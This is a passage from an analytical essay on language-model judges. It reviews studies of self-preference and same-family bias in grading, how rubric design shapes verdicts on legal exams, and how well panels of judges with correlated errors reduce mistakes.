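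Rank 1 is the best, so a positive rank bias means that a model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, and the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7, so Sol's rank bias was about 3 positions. The quality of the answers cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. Even a poor answer can show bias if the model that wrote it ranks it sixth and everyone else ranks it eighth.

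However, Opus's rank bias of 0.97 doesn't show that Opus is less biased than Sol, because 0.97 is almost the highest value Opus could get. The outside judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only about one position.

The other solution looks only at failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ask how often a judge wrongly gives credit on criteria where an answer deserved none:

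false-pass ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

In one test, GPT-5 judged whether computer programs would pass certain checks. It wrongly predicted a pass on 128 of the 337 checks that its own programs failed, or 38.0%. For programs by unrelated models, the average was 1.9%, so the ratio of the two shares was about 20. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. General leniency cancels out because it raises both shares.

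This measure requires knowing which answers actually failed. A computer can check this for a program, but experts would have to decide it for a legal or theological argument.

### Eight judges and 620 clinical questions

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that American physicians asked while caring for patients. Eight models each answered every question, then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which.

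| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
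| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The main rubric covered accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without this rubric, the average was 1.26, so the rubric neither caused nor prevented the bias. In 200 simulated consultations, where another model played the patient, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, with no clear difference between short and long conversations.

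The score column compares a judge's score for its own answer with the outside judges' scores for that answer, so it reflects both self-preference and strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all their competitors. A strict judge can do both by giving every answer a low score but its own a slightly higher one.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so no physician's verdict shows which judge was right, and the outside judges' average only reflects the opinion of other models. Sol may have overrated its own answers by three positions, or it may have recognised merits that the others missed. All eight judges are unlikely to have been right about their own answers while the rest were wrong, but the study doesn't show how much of any one judge's figure is error.

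### Self-preference on a checklist

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when judges used a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, which leaves less room for taste than a ranking does. They tested 12 judges from five model families, first on criteria that a computer can verify. For simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 judges had false-pass ratios above 1, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. The results were stronger for computer programs, with ratios clearly above 1 for most judges.

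GPT-5's ratio of 20 is an outlier. Its programs rarely failed, and the faults in those that did were probably harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest group.

The next test used HealthBench, where the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five model judges, not from physicians. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it raised its own overall score by 4.6 points out of 100, after allowing for how generously it scored models in general. The largest shift was 10.9 points, by Gemma 3 4B, a very small model. A few points can matter when the best models have similar scores.

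Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference is worse on negative criteria, which describe faults, and on subjective themes such as communication, but the evidence is mixed. When an answer was the judge's own, a negative criterion raised the odds of undeserved credit by only a further 8%. The communication theme multiplied those odds by 6.5, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 38. Criteria that assessed the quality of the communication showed no such effect. The odds roughly doubled for emergency referrals, and that estimate is more precise.

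### Why some judges were harder on themselves

Four of the 12 judges had HealthBench ratios clearly below 1, which seems to conflict with the medical study's eight positive results. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17.0% of its own failures and 24.1% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 0.71. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 0.90.

Part of the explanation is that a judge ranking answers must place its own above or below each rival, while a judge with a checklist can consider one answer at a time. On the simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in checklist grading. The medical study also found negative self-preference for two judges when it used scores instead of ranks.

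The false-pass ratio also compares failures by different models, and some failures are easier to spot than others. Haiku's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 when Pombal and colleagues compared its answers only with those of models of similar quality. Maverick's stayed at 0.71, so it seems to have judged its own answers more strictly. The medical study had no Llama judge, and its other models were newer than those in the checklist study.

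The reference vote had a smaller influence. It included judges from every family, which tends to hide self-preference because a biased vote becomes part of the standard. When each model's own family was left out of the vote, the ratio for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26, but Maverick's hardly changed.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found bias in both directions. They gave 20 judges pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no meaningful preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest tendency against its own answers. The method relies on the two scoring models being right that the answers were equal, and a judge that writes in a style most judges dislike would also appear biased against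 itself.

### Bias or guesswork?

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer do badly on questions they can't answer themselves. So a judge will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies often mistook such guesses for self-preference.

One control for self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On questions about a reading passage, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better answer, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B rated its own wrong answers lower than other models'.

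About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined remained statistically significant. Other researchers often quote their finding that uncertainty explains almost 90% of measured self-preference. The exact figure, 89.6%, has that meaning in the paper's introduction but refers to a different quantity in the abstract, so the results for individual judges are safer to use.

GPT-5 still favours its own answers on HealthBench under a similar control. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answer as Claude's.

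Reasoning at length before giving a verdict may help weaker judges more than strong ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that such reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on questions with checkable answers. Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and saw no reduction in self-preference on simple instructions.

### Family preference

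*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, without showing any judge its own answers. Judges from four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared answers to 194 general questions. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other three judges.

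Awuni and colleagues also show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families can easily mislead, because the families' answers differ in quality. On that comparison, Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looks neutral, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the answers held fixed, judges from both families favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The researchers also had people compare some of the answers, and allowing for the human verdicts didn't reduce the effect.

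In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each model's verdict on its own answer, but the two published averages allow a rough estimate of the rest. Let x be the advantage an answer gets from its own model and y the advantage it gets from the other model in the family, both measured against judges from other families. Then:

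(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

x − y/7 = 1.22

The second equation holds because the related model is one of the seven outside judges. Solving the two equations gives an x of about 1.4 and a y of about 1.2. A relative therefore favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did, so most of the bias would remain if a relative graded a model's answers in its place.

Studies differ on whether judges favour models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three model families and found no detectable preference in any of them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which used human labels and unrelated control judges in at least seven languages, found positive bias values for most pairs of judge and related model. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the preference came mainly from the Google judge and was negligible in the Anthropic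 and OpenAI judges. The size of the bias seems to depend on the particular judge.

### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that model judges favour a familiar style. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and text from its own family tends to be more predictable to it. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned same-family answers about twice the probability per word that they assigned other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference for same-family answers by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

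Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having another model rewrite both answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The rewriting left the content largely unchanged, so much of the bias must have come from the wording.

A judge might also recognise its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The false-pass ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it rates the program as correct, in which case recognition isn't the cause.

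Labels can bias judges even when they don't recognise their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, seven judges gave their own sets higher scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

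They then labelled sets as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen the set, and all ten judges showed the effect.

In the medical study, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the average rank bias, from 1.24 to 1.15, which seems to show the opposite. But a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies a judge's own answer only if the judge can recognise the name as its own, whereas the label "your own" is explicit. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, but most of the bias in the medical study was present even when the names were hidden.

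Shared training data is a third possible cause. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that developers train models on overlapping text, so a judge may favour a familiar writing style even when the test includes none of its relatives.

### When the judge agrees with its own conclusion

A model also tends to agree with what it wrote. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, points out that in an earlier experiment, models seemed to prefer passages they had written themselves, but those passages repeated opinions the models already held. The experiment therefore could not separate a preference for their own text from a preference for their own opinions.

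Suppose a model favours the Shafi'i view that Islamic law prescribes funeral prayers for an absent body. It will probably write a Shafi'i answer, and may then rank that answer above a Hanafi one. If most of the other judges favour the Hanafi view, the model will have a positive rank bias, even if it would have ranked an unrelated model's Shafi'i answer just as highly. The bias would come from the model's prior view of the law, so rewriting the answers in one style wouldn't remove it.

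Researchers could test whether a judge is favouring its own style or its own opinion by having every model write the best case for each side of a question. A judge that favours its own style would prefer its own model's answer on both sides, while one that follows its opinion would prefer the answers that reach its conclusion, whichever model wrote them.

No published study appears to have tested self-preference on legal or theological answers or on literary interpretations. The nearest evidence is the story-element experiment and *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judges compared comments on stories. Family preferences there were small, and the Qwen judge chose its own family's comments 2.8 percentage points less often than the other judges did. Neither study involved arguments about what a text means. LALA would be a good place to look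 for self-preference, because its judge for literary analysis was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest rank bias in the medical study, and human experts had graded answers to the original questions.

### How far pooling judges helps

Averaging a panel's scores dilutes any one judge's bias towards its own answer. With three judges, the average moves by only a third as much as the biased judge's score, though that can still decide a close ranking.

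In the medical study, self-preference changed the order of two models even with eight judges. Across all the judges' rankings, Sol's answers had an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5's had 4.39, so Sol came out ahead. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers changes the averages to about 4.7 for Sol and 4.5 for Sonnet, which puts Sonnet ahead. Both models ranked their own answers, but the effects didn't cancel out because Sol's bias was much larger.

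In the checklist study, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the largest judge from each of five families, with mixed results. On the computer programs, the false-pass ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the simple instructions, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy of the panel's members mattered more than how many families they came from.

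Pooling judges' verdicts can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which five older models chose between product descriptions by people and by models. Each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Any extra preference for a model's own descriptions was too small to detect. A panel of all five would therefore have strongly favoured the model-written text, even if no member favoured its own. The same shared preference might help explain why several of BenGER's judges scored model-written legal solutions higher than the human reviewers did.

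## How much does the verdict depend on the rubric?

Pooling several judges doesn't change the standard they apply. Researchers can find out how much that standard matters by keeping the judge and the answers the same and varying only the information in the prompt about what makes a good answer. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did this with 27 models and 87 German exam scripts. Of the scripts, 71 deal with one criminal-law case, which students wrote up at home over several months. The other 16 come from a five-hour mock exam on one public-law case.

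Each model graded every script three times under each of four prompts. The bare prompt contained little more than the case, the script and the grading scale. The others added instructions for graders, together with a sample solution, a rubric that assigns points to the expected steps, or both. The figures are weighted kappas with the human grades:

| Judge and exam | Bare prompt | Sample solution | Rubric | Both |
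|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, criminal law | .31 | .39 | .56 | .60 |
| GPT-5, public law | .58 | .79 | .85 | .91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | .16 | .43 | .48 | .57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | .57 | .68 | .86 | .88 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | .18 | .15 | .15 | .09 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | .60 | .47 | .40 | .36 |

The rubric helped GPT-5 and Gemini more than the sample solution did. A sample solution gives the correct law but not the weight of each step, so these models may have lacked the examiner's priorities more than legal knowledge. But the rubric also lists the expected steps, so the experiment can't fully separate these two explanations.

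The same additions made GPT-5.1 a worse judge. With the full prompt, agreement in public law was .91 for GPT-5 but only .36 for GPT-5.1. A rubric therefore has to be tested again with each new judge.

In public law, GPT-5's .91 equals the agreement between the course instructor and assistants who graded with the same rubric. But there were only 16 scripts, so chance alone can change this figure a lot. Random grades on the same scripts had an average kappa of .07, with a standard deviation of .37. For criminal law, there is no figure for agreement among the human graders.

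Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower in criminal law because the task was more open-ended and the scripts were about four times as long. It may also matter who wrote the rubrics and when. In public law, the instructor designed the exam, wrote the solution and the rubric, and assigned the grades that GPT-5 was meant to match. In criminal law, research assistants had graded the scripts from a sample solution, and a legal expert wrote the rubric later, for the experiment. GPT-5 may have followed that rubric well and still disagreed with graders who had never used it.

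### American finals and Korean judgments

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade final exams in four subjects at leading American law schools. According to Nagl's survey, GPT-5's grades for 205 scripts correlated with the professors' grades at .66 to .80 without a rubric and at .78 to .93 with the professor's own rubric. Asking for a separate score on each rubric element didn't help further, and neither did comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric in the prompt.

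There is little data on how consistently humans grade, because only one question was graded twice by a professor. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference could be due to chance. Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest disagreements between professor and model and found mistakes by both.

The content of the standard seems to matter more than its form. The judge that Nagl and colleagues used for BenGER applied general criteria when it reached its correlation of .76, but it also had a reference solution for each case. Nagl's survey cites another AI judge of legal answers that had general criteria but no reference solutions. That judge's correctness scores correlated with experts' scores at only .02 to .08.

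*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) takes its rubrics from Korean court judgments. A model broke each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim at the top and the issues that decide it below. In one case, a family claims on an accident policy after a man's death. The insurer must pay if the death was sudden, accidental and externally caused, and the last point depends on whether he choked or collapsed from an existing illness. The AI judge checks whether an answer raises each issue and resolves it as the court did.

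Two groups of licensed lawyers used these trees to grade answers to 44 problems, and the groups agreed with each other at an alpha of .87. The GPT and Gemini judges, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the lawyers at .62 to .74. In a closer look at one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, most errors came from grading too leniently, because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the one in the rubric but not the same.

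Lee and colleagues then replaced the tree with a single score from 0 to 10. The model judges still had the full judgment and short descriptions of what scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. Every pair of model judges agreed less on this scale than with the tree, which shows that issue trees make models more consistent with one another. The comparison doesn't show whether the trees also bring models closer to lawyers, because the lawyers didn't grade on the 0-to-10 scale.

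### Attorneys who judged better without a rubric

The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *JudgmentBench* used 30 tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting the best objection to a subpoena. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, following instructions that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Fifty-one attorneys judged the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

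Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' verdicts and measured how closely the results matched the intended order. The average rank correlation was .91 for the pairwise choices and .15 for the rubric scores. The pairwise method was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per evaluation, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Pooling makes the difference look larger than it was for a single attorney, because with enough votes even a modest tendency in the right direction produces a nearly perfect order. A single pairwise choice favoured the higher level 67% of the time and the rubric scores did so 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

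GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Its pairwise rankings correlated with the attorneys' pairwise rankings at .38, while its rubric rankings correlated with theirs at .20. Its correlations with the intended order were .42 for pairwise choices and −.25 for rubric scores, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order.

Penalty points explain much of that reversal. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer answers give a judge more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference for the attorneys.

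### Were the better answers really better?

The attorneys recovered the order in Claude's instructions, but nobody had independently established that each "excellent" answer was the best legal work. An attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the variation realistic. But the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but badly reasoned. They also made the better answers longer, so always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

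Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer and left the "excellent" one unchanged. The share of choices favouring the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about two-thirds. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily bias, since a longer memo may cover more of what a client needs.

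Newer judges are another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher level in 89% of pairs, far more often than the attorneys did. It may have better legal judgment, but it may also have responded more consistently to length or other traces of the instructions.

Another experiment partly addresses the objection that real answers have mixed strengths. Claude wrote answers that were strong on some qualities and weaker on others, and GPT-5.4 still recovered the intended order more often when it compared answers in pairs (58%) than when it scored them with a rubric (45%). No attorneys judged these answers, and the differences between them again came from prompting.

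The rubrics may also have poorly matched the qualities that Claude varied. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness. When Yang and colleagues compared attorneys' scores on single criteria across levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if two memos both mention the correct filing deadline, both earn the point, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses it. *JudgmentBench* therefore gives good reason to doubt that a rubric captures everything experienced lawyers notice, but weaker reason to think that their pairwise choices measure legal quality. On the American finals, which used real scripts, pairwise comparison had no advantage once the judge had the rubric.

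### Errors that outweigh everything else

A rubric can also mislead when the judge has all the right criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. None of the models passed the written part, which gives candidates two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment, for up to 100 points.

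Nagl's survey reports that the official committee gave three model-written judgments 8 to 37 points and failed them all for cardinal errors, which are serious enough on their own to fail a script. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points.

Adding up points for separate criteria can produce such a gap. The Chamber has to check the formal requirements before it considers the dispute, and it can reject a late appeal. Suppose a candidate overlooks a missed deadline but does everything else perfectly, and orders the city to award the contract to someone else. If the deadline is worth 10 of the 100 points, the candidate gets 90. An examiner might well fail the script, because the Chamber should never have reached the questions that earned the candidate those points.

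Adding up points lets good work elsewhere make up for any mistake. If a mistake is too serious for that, the rubric needs a separate rule, such as a maximum of 30 points for a judgment that grants a late appeal. Chao's cap on the score of answers that deny a core Christian doctrine is one such rule.

Such a cap works only if the judge notices the error. The Polish judge may have seen the errors and deducted too little, or it may have missed them, in which case a cap would have changed nothing. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether a cap would have worked here. Examiners also disagree about which errors are fatal, so whoever writes the cap has to side with some of them against others. Three judgments are too few to show how often a model judge makes such a mistake, but the gap of at least 48 points is far larger than ordinary disagreement over partial credit.

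### Yes-or-no criteria and partial credit

In *LexRubric*, Chen and colleagues limit each yes-or-no criterion to a single requirement. Citing a provision, stating when it applies and applying it to the facts are three separate criteria. If they were combined, a judge would have to decide whether to pass an answer that did only two of the three.

Nagl reports that graders agree more closely on yes-or-no criteria than on partial credit or finer scales. But some of that agreement comes from recording less detail. If the criterion is "considers the opposing argument", an essay that mentions the argument in one sentence and an essay that carefully rebuts it over a page both get a yes. Two graders will rarely disagree about either essay, but the grade doesn't distinguish between them.

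Splitting the criteria further can recover some of the detail, though Nagl finds this doesn't always improve agreement. On the American finals, the most detailed rubric gave the best results, but that pattern rests on only four exams. Nagl proposes a step for each part of the expected legal analysis, with a few yes-or-no requirements in each. The judge should also be able to mark a requirement as "not applicable" or "uncertain". Otherwise a student who had no reason to discuss a point looks the same as one who forgot it.

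### Points for results and points for reasons

The Korean rubrics give 5 of their 10 points for predicting the court's final order, 2 for raising the issues in the judgment, and 3 for resolving them as the court did. Suppose a case has four issues. An answer discusses all four and agrees with the court on three, but argues the decisive one the other way and so reaches the opposite order. It earns 2 points for raising the issues and 2.25 for resolving three of them as the court did. Its total of 4.25 is lower than the 5 points an answer would earn for naming the right order without discussing any issues.

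The scheme makes sense for Lee and colleagues' purpose, which was to test whether models can predict judgments. They also left out cases where the judge has discretion over the order, such as the length of a sentence. But the judgments come from district courts, and a court of appeal might have sided with the first answer, so that answer's 4.25 would be hard to defend as a grade for legal argument.

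Nagl argues that points should be given for reasoning, because giving them for the result alone rewards guessing and penalises defensible alternatives. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide how much authority an argument needs, which the Thai examiners' regulation left open.

### Repairing a rubric

The sale of the misidentified painting shows how a rubric can fail a defensible answer. Suppose a valuer had told the seller that the painting was a copy, and the exam asks what claims the seller has now that it has turned out to be an original. In this invented exam, the examiner's solution is that the seller can undo the sale, and the rubric follows it closely. Three students answer:

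- Ana argues that neither party took the risk of the mistake, so the seller can undo the sale. The painting goes back, and so does the price.
- Ben argues that the seller took the risk by relying on a single opinion, so the sale stands. He then examines whether the valuer must pay for the loss.
- Cem writes, without giving reasons, that the seller gets the painting back and must repay the price.

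Ana's and Ben's answers are both sound by the standards of their teachers.

| Original criterion | Points | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the shared mistake and states the legal test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concludes that the seller can undo the sale | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| States that the painting and the price go back | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

A model judge could apply every line of the rubric correctly and still rank Cem's guess far above Ben's argument. Telling the judge to "accept defensible alternatives" might not help much, because the rubric has no points for anything Ben wrote after the legal test.

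The first change to the rubric is to give credit for the argument about risk, whichever conclusion it supports. The second is to specify a separate next step for each conclusion.

| Repaired criterion | Points | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the shared mistake and states the legal test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Argues from the facts who bore the risk, and draws the conclusion that follows | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
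| *If the sale is undone:* explains what each side must return | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| *If the sale stands:* examines whether the valuer is liable for the loss | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The last two criteria are alternatives, so the maximum is still 10. A student who argues that the sale is both void and valid must not earn points under both alternatives, and the judge must not choose the one that gives the higher total. A fourth student who upholds the sale for a bad reason loses points for the argument about risk but can still earn all 4 for a good analysis of the valuer's liability, so the mistake counts only once.

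The examiner has to be confident that the two final steps are about equally hard. If the step on the valuer's liability is much harder, Ben has to do more than Ana to earn the same 4 points.

The repaired rubric also covers only the routes the examiner foresaw. A fifth student might argue that the sale stands but the buyer must pay a higher price. Nagl recommends that the judge pass such an answer to the examiner instead of forcing it into an existing route.

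### Who writes the rubric

Expert rubrics are expensive, while a model can draft a rubric in moments. For *LexRubric*, three legal experts worked on each question in turn, at $44 to $74 per expert, and annotating 872 questions cost about $154,000.

In the comparisons that Nagl cites, rubrics written by models fell short of those written by experts, and letting a model elaborate a human rubric lowered agreement. The models in those comparisons had to work out what a good answer contains without a reference solution. In the clinical completeness study, judges performed close to chance when they used the checklists a model wrote for one set of medical questions.

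Drafting the rubric from an expert text seems to work better. A model extracted the issue trees from court judgments, and Lee and colleagues corrected those in the test set by hand. The two groups of Korean lawyers applied the trees almost identically, which shows that the criteria were clear, but not that the lawyers would have chosen the same issues or points. A court's judgment or an examiner's solution doesn't state what each step is worth or which other routes deserve equal credit. If a model drafts the rubric, somebody still has to make those decisions or accept the model's.

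Even expert rubrics can take on assumptions from models. Chen and colleagues had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question and flagged the rubric if a smaller model clearly outscored a larger one, or if the scores barely differed. An AI system proposed repairs, legal experts confirmed them, and the team dropped questions that still didn't separate the models. This catches vague criteria, but it could also remove a valid criterion on which the smaller model actually gave the better answer.

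### What the author has decided before the judge begins

Before a model judge reads any answers, whoever wrote the rubric has decided which issues matter, how many points each is worth, which conclusions can earn full marks and which errors good work can't offset. In the painting exam, changing those decisions raised Ben's score from 2 points to 10 with the same judge and the same answer.

The judge must still decide whether Ben's argument follows from the facts, or whether an answer has raised the legal issue in the rubric or only a similar one. The Korean results show that lawyers can agree with each other on these decisions more consistently than models agree with lawyers. But these decisions are narrower than deciding what a good answer is, so high agreement on them is mainly evidence that the judge can apply someone else's standard.

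That is also the best interpretation of GPT-5's .91 in public law. The instructor had already decided how a good solution should weigh the issues, and GPT-5 reproduced those decisions on 16 scripts. Another instructor could have weighted the same case differently, and a judge that followed the new rubric equally well would have given different grades.

The rubric's author probably determines even more of the verdict in theology and literary interpretation. FaithfulBench's guidance specifies in advance which direction good advice should take, and LALA's ideal answer on *Othello* settles the main interpretive question.

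## Which safeguards make a model judge more trustworthy?

Even with a good rubric, a model judge can misread an answer, grade too harshly or give credit for an argument the student never made. Examiners and developers can catch some of these errors by adding more judges, comparing the judge's grades with experts' grades, testing it on answers whose correct grades they know, or sending difficult answers to a person, but no single method catches them all.

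### Panels of judges

A panel of model judges can outvote a mistake that only one member makes. Suppose three judges each wrongly fail 10 out of 100 sound essays on *Othello*. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will wrongly fail only about 3 essays, because at least two judges have to wrongly fail the same essay.

Now suppose six of the essays defend an unusual reading that none of the judges accepts. Each judge fails those six and four others at random. The majority vote still fails all six, plus an average of about half an essay from the rest. Adding judges with the same blind spot wouldn't change the unanimous verdict on the six.

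The main evidence on panels in law comes from Al Zubaer and colleagues, who had three fairly small open models grade the 71 criminal-law scripts with the rubric and the sample solution. The panel had a weighted kappa of .49 with the human grades, compared with .34 for its best member and .60 for GPT-5 alone. *GPBam* cites the study for the finding that a panel can match examiners more closely than any single model, by up to .15, but that figure is the gain over the panel's own best member.

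The panel reached a kappa of .49 by taking the lowest of the three grades for each script. With the median grade, kappa was only .37. Most of the gain therefore probably came from correcting generous grading, and subtracting a few points from one model's grades might have done the same. On the 16 public-law scripts, the median of the same three models did slightly worse than the best member (.77 against .79). A panel of three larger open models did better there, raising kappa from .79 to .88 with the median, but it gained only .01 in criminal law.

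Several studies from 2026 measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had them pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops. All three convert the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into a number of effective votes for a panel of n judges:

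effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the judges' errors are unrelated, r is 0 and every judge counts fully, but when their errors are identical, r is 1 and the whole panel counts as one judge.

| Study | Panel | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 model families | .39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open models | .21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | .56 | 1.4 |
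| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | .36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's main test counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from that of the majority of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority answers, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

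The three strongest judges shared the most errors, although they come from different developers. Each was right on about 92% of the pairs, and their majority vote was right on 93%, so the panel added very little. Strong models may fail only on the hardest cases, and therefore on the same ones. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, which good judges would all disagree with.

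The number of effective votes measures how independent a panel's judges are, not how accurate the panel is. *SynthAVE*'s panel had only 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any of its members. Hossain and colleagues also tested an 11-judge panel that mixed strong and weak models. It had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest judges.

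None of these studies involved interpretive arguments. Running a few more judges is cheap, and a panel also reduces the effect of any one model's bias toward its own answers. The main danger is that people will treat a unanimous panel as strong evidence, even though all 26 models in the Thai bar study left out the same examiner's view.

### Calibration on expert grades

Calibration means comparing a judge's grades with expert grades on a sample of answers and correcting the judge where it differs consistently. It corrects for harshness and leniency, which correlation doesn't measure. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. The study couldn't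 measure agreement among the human graders because each essay had only one published set of scores.

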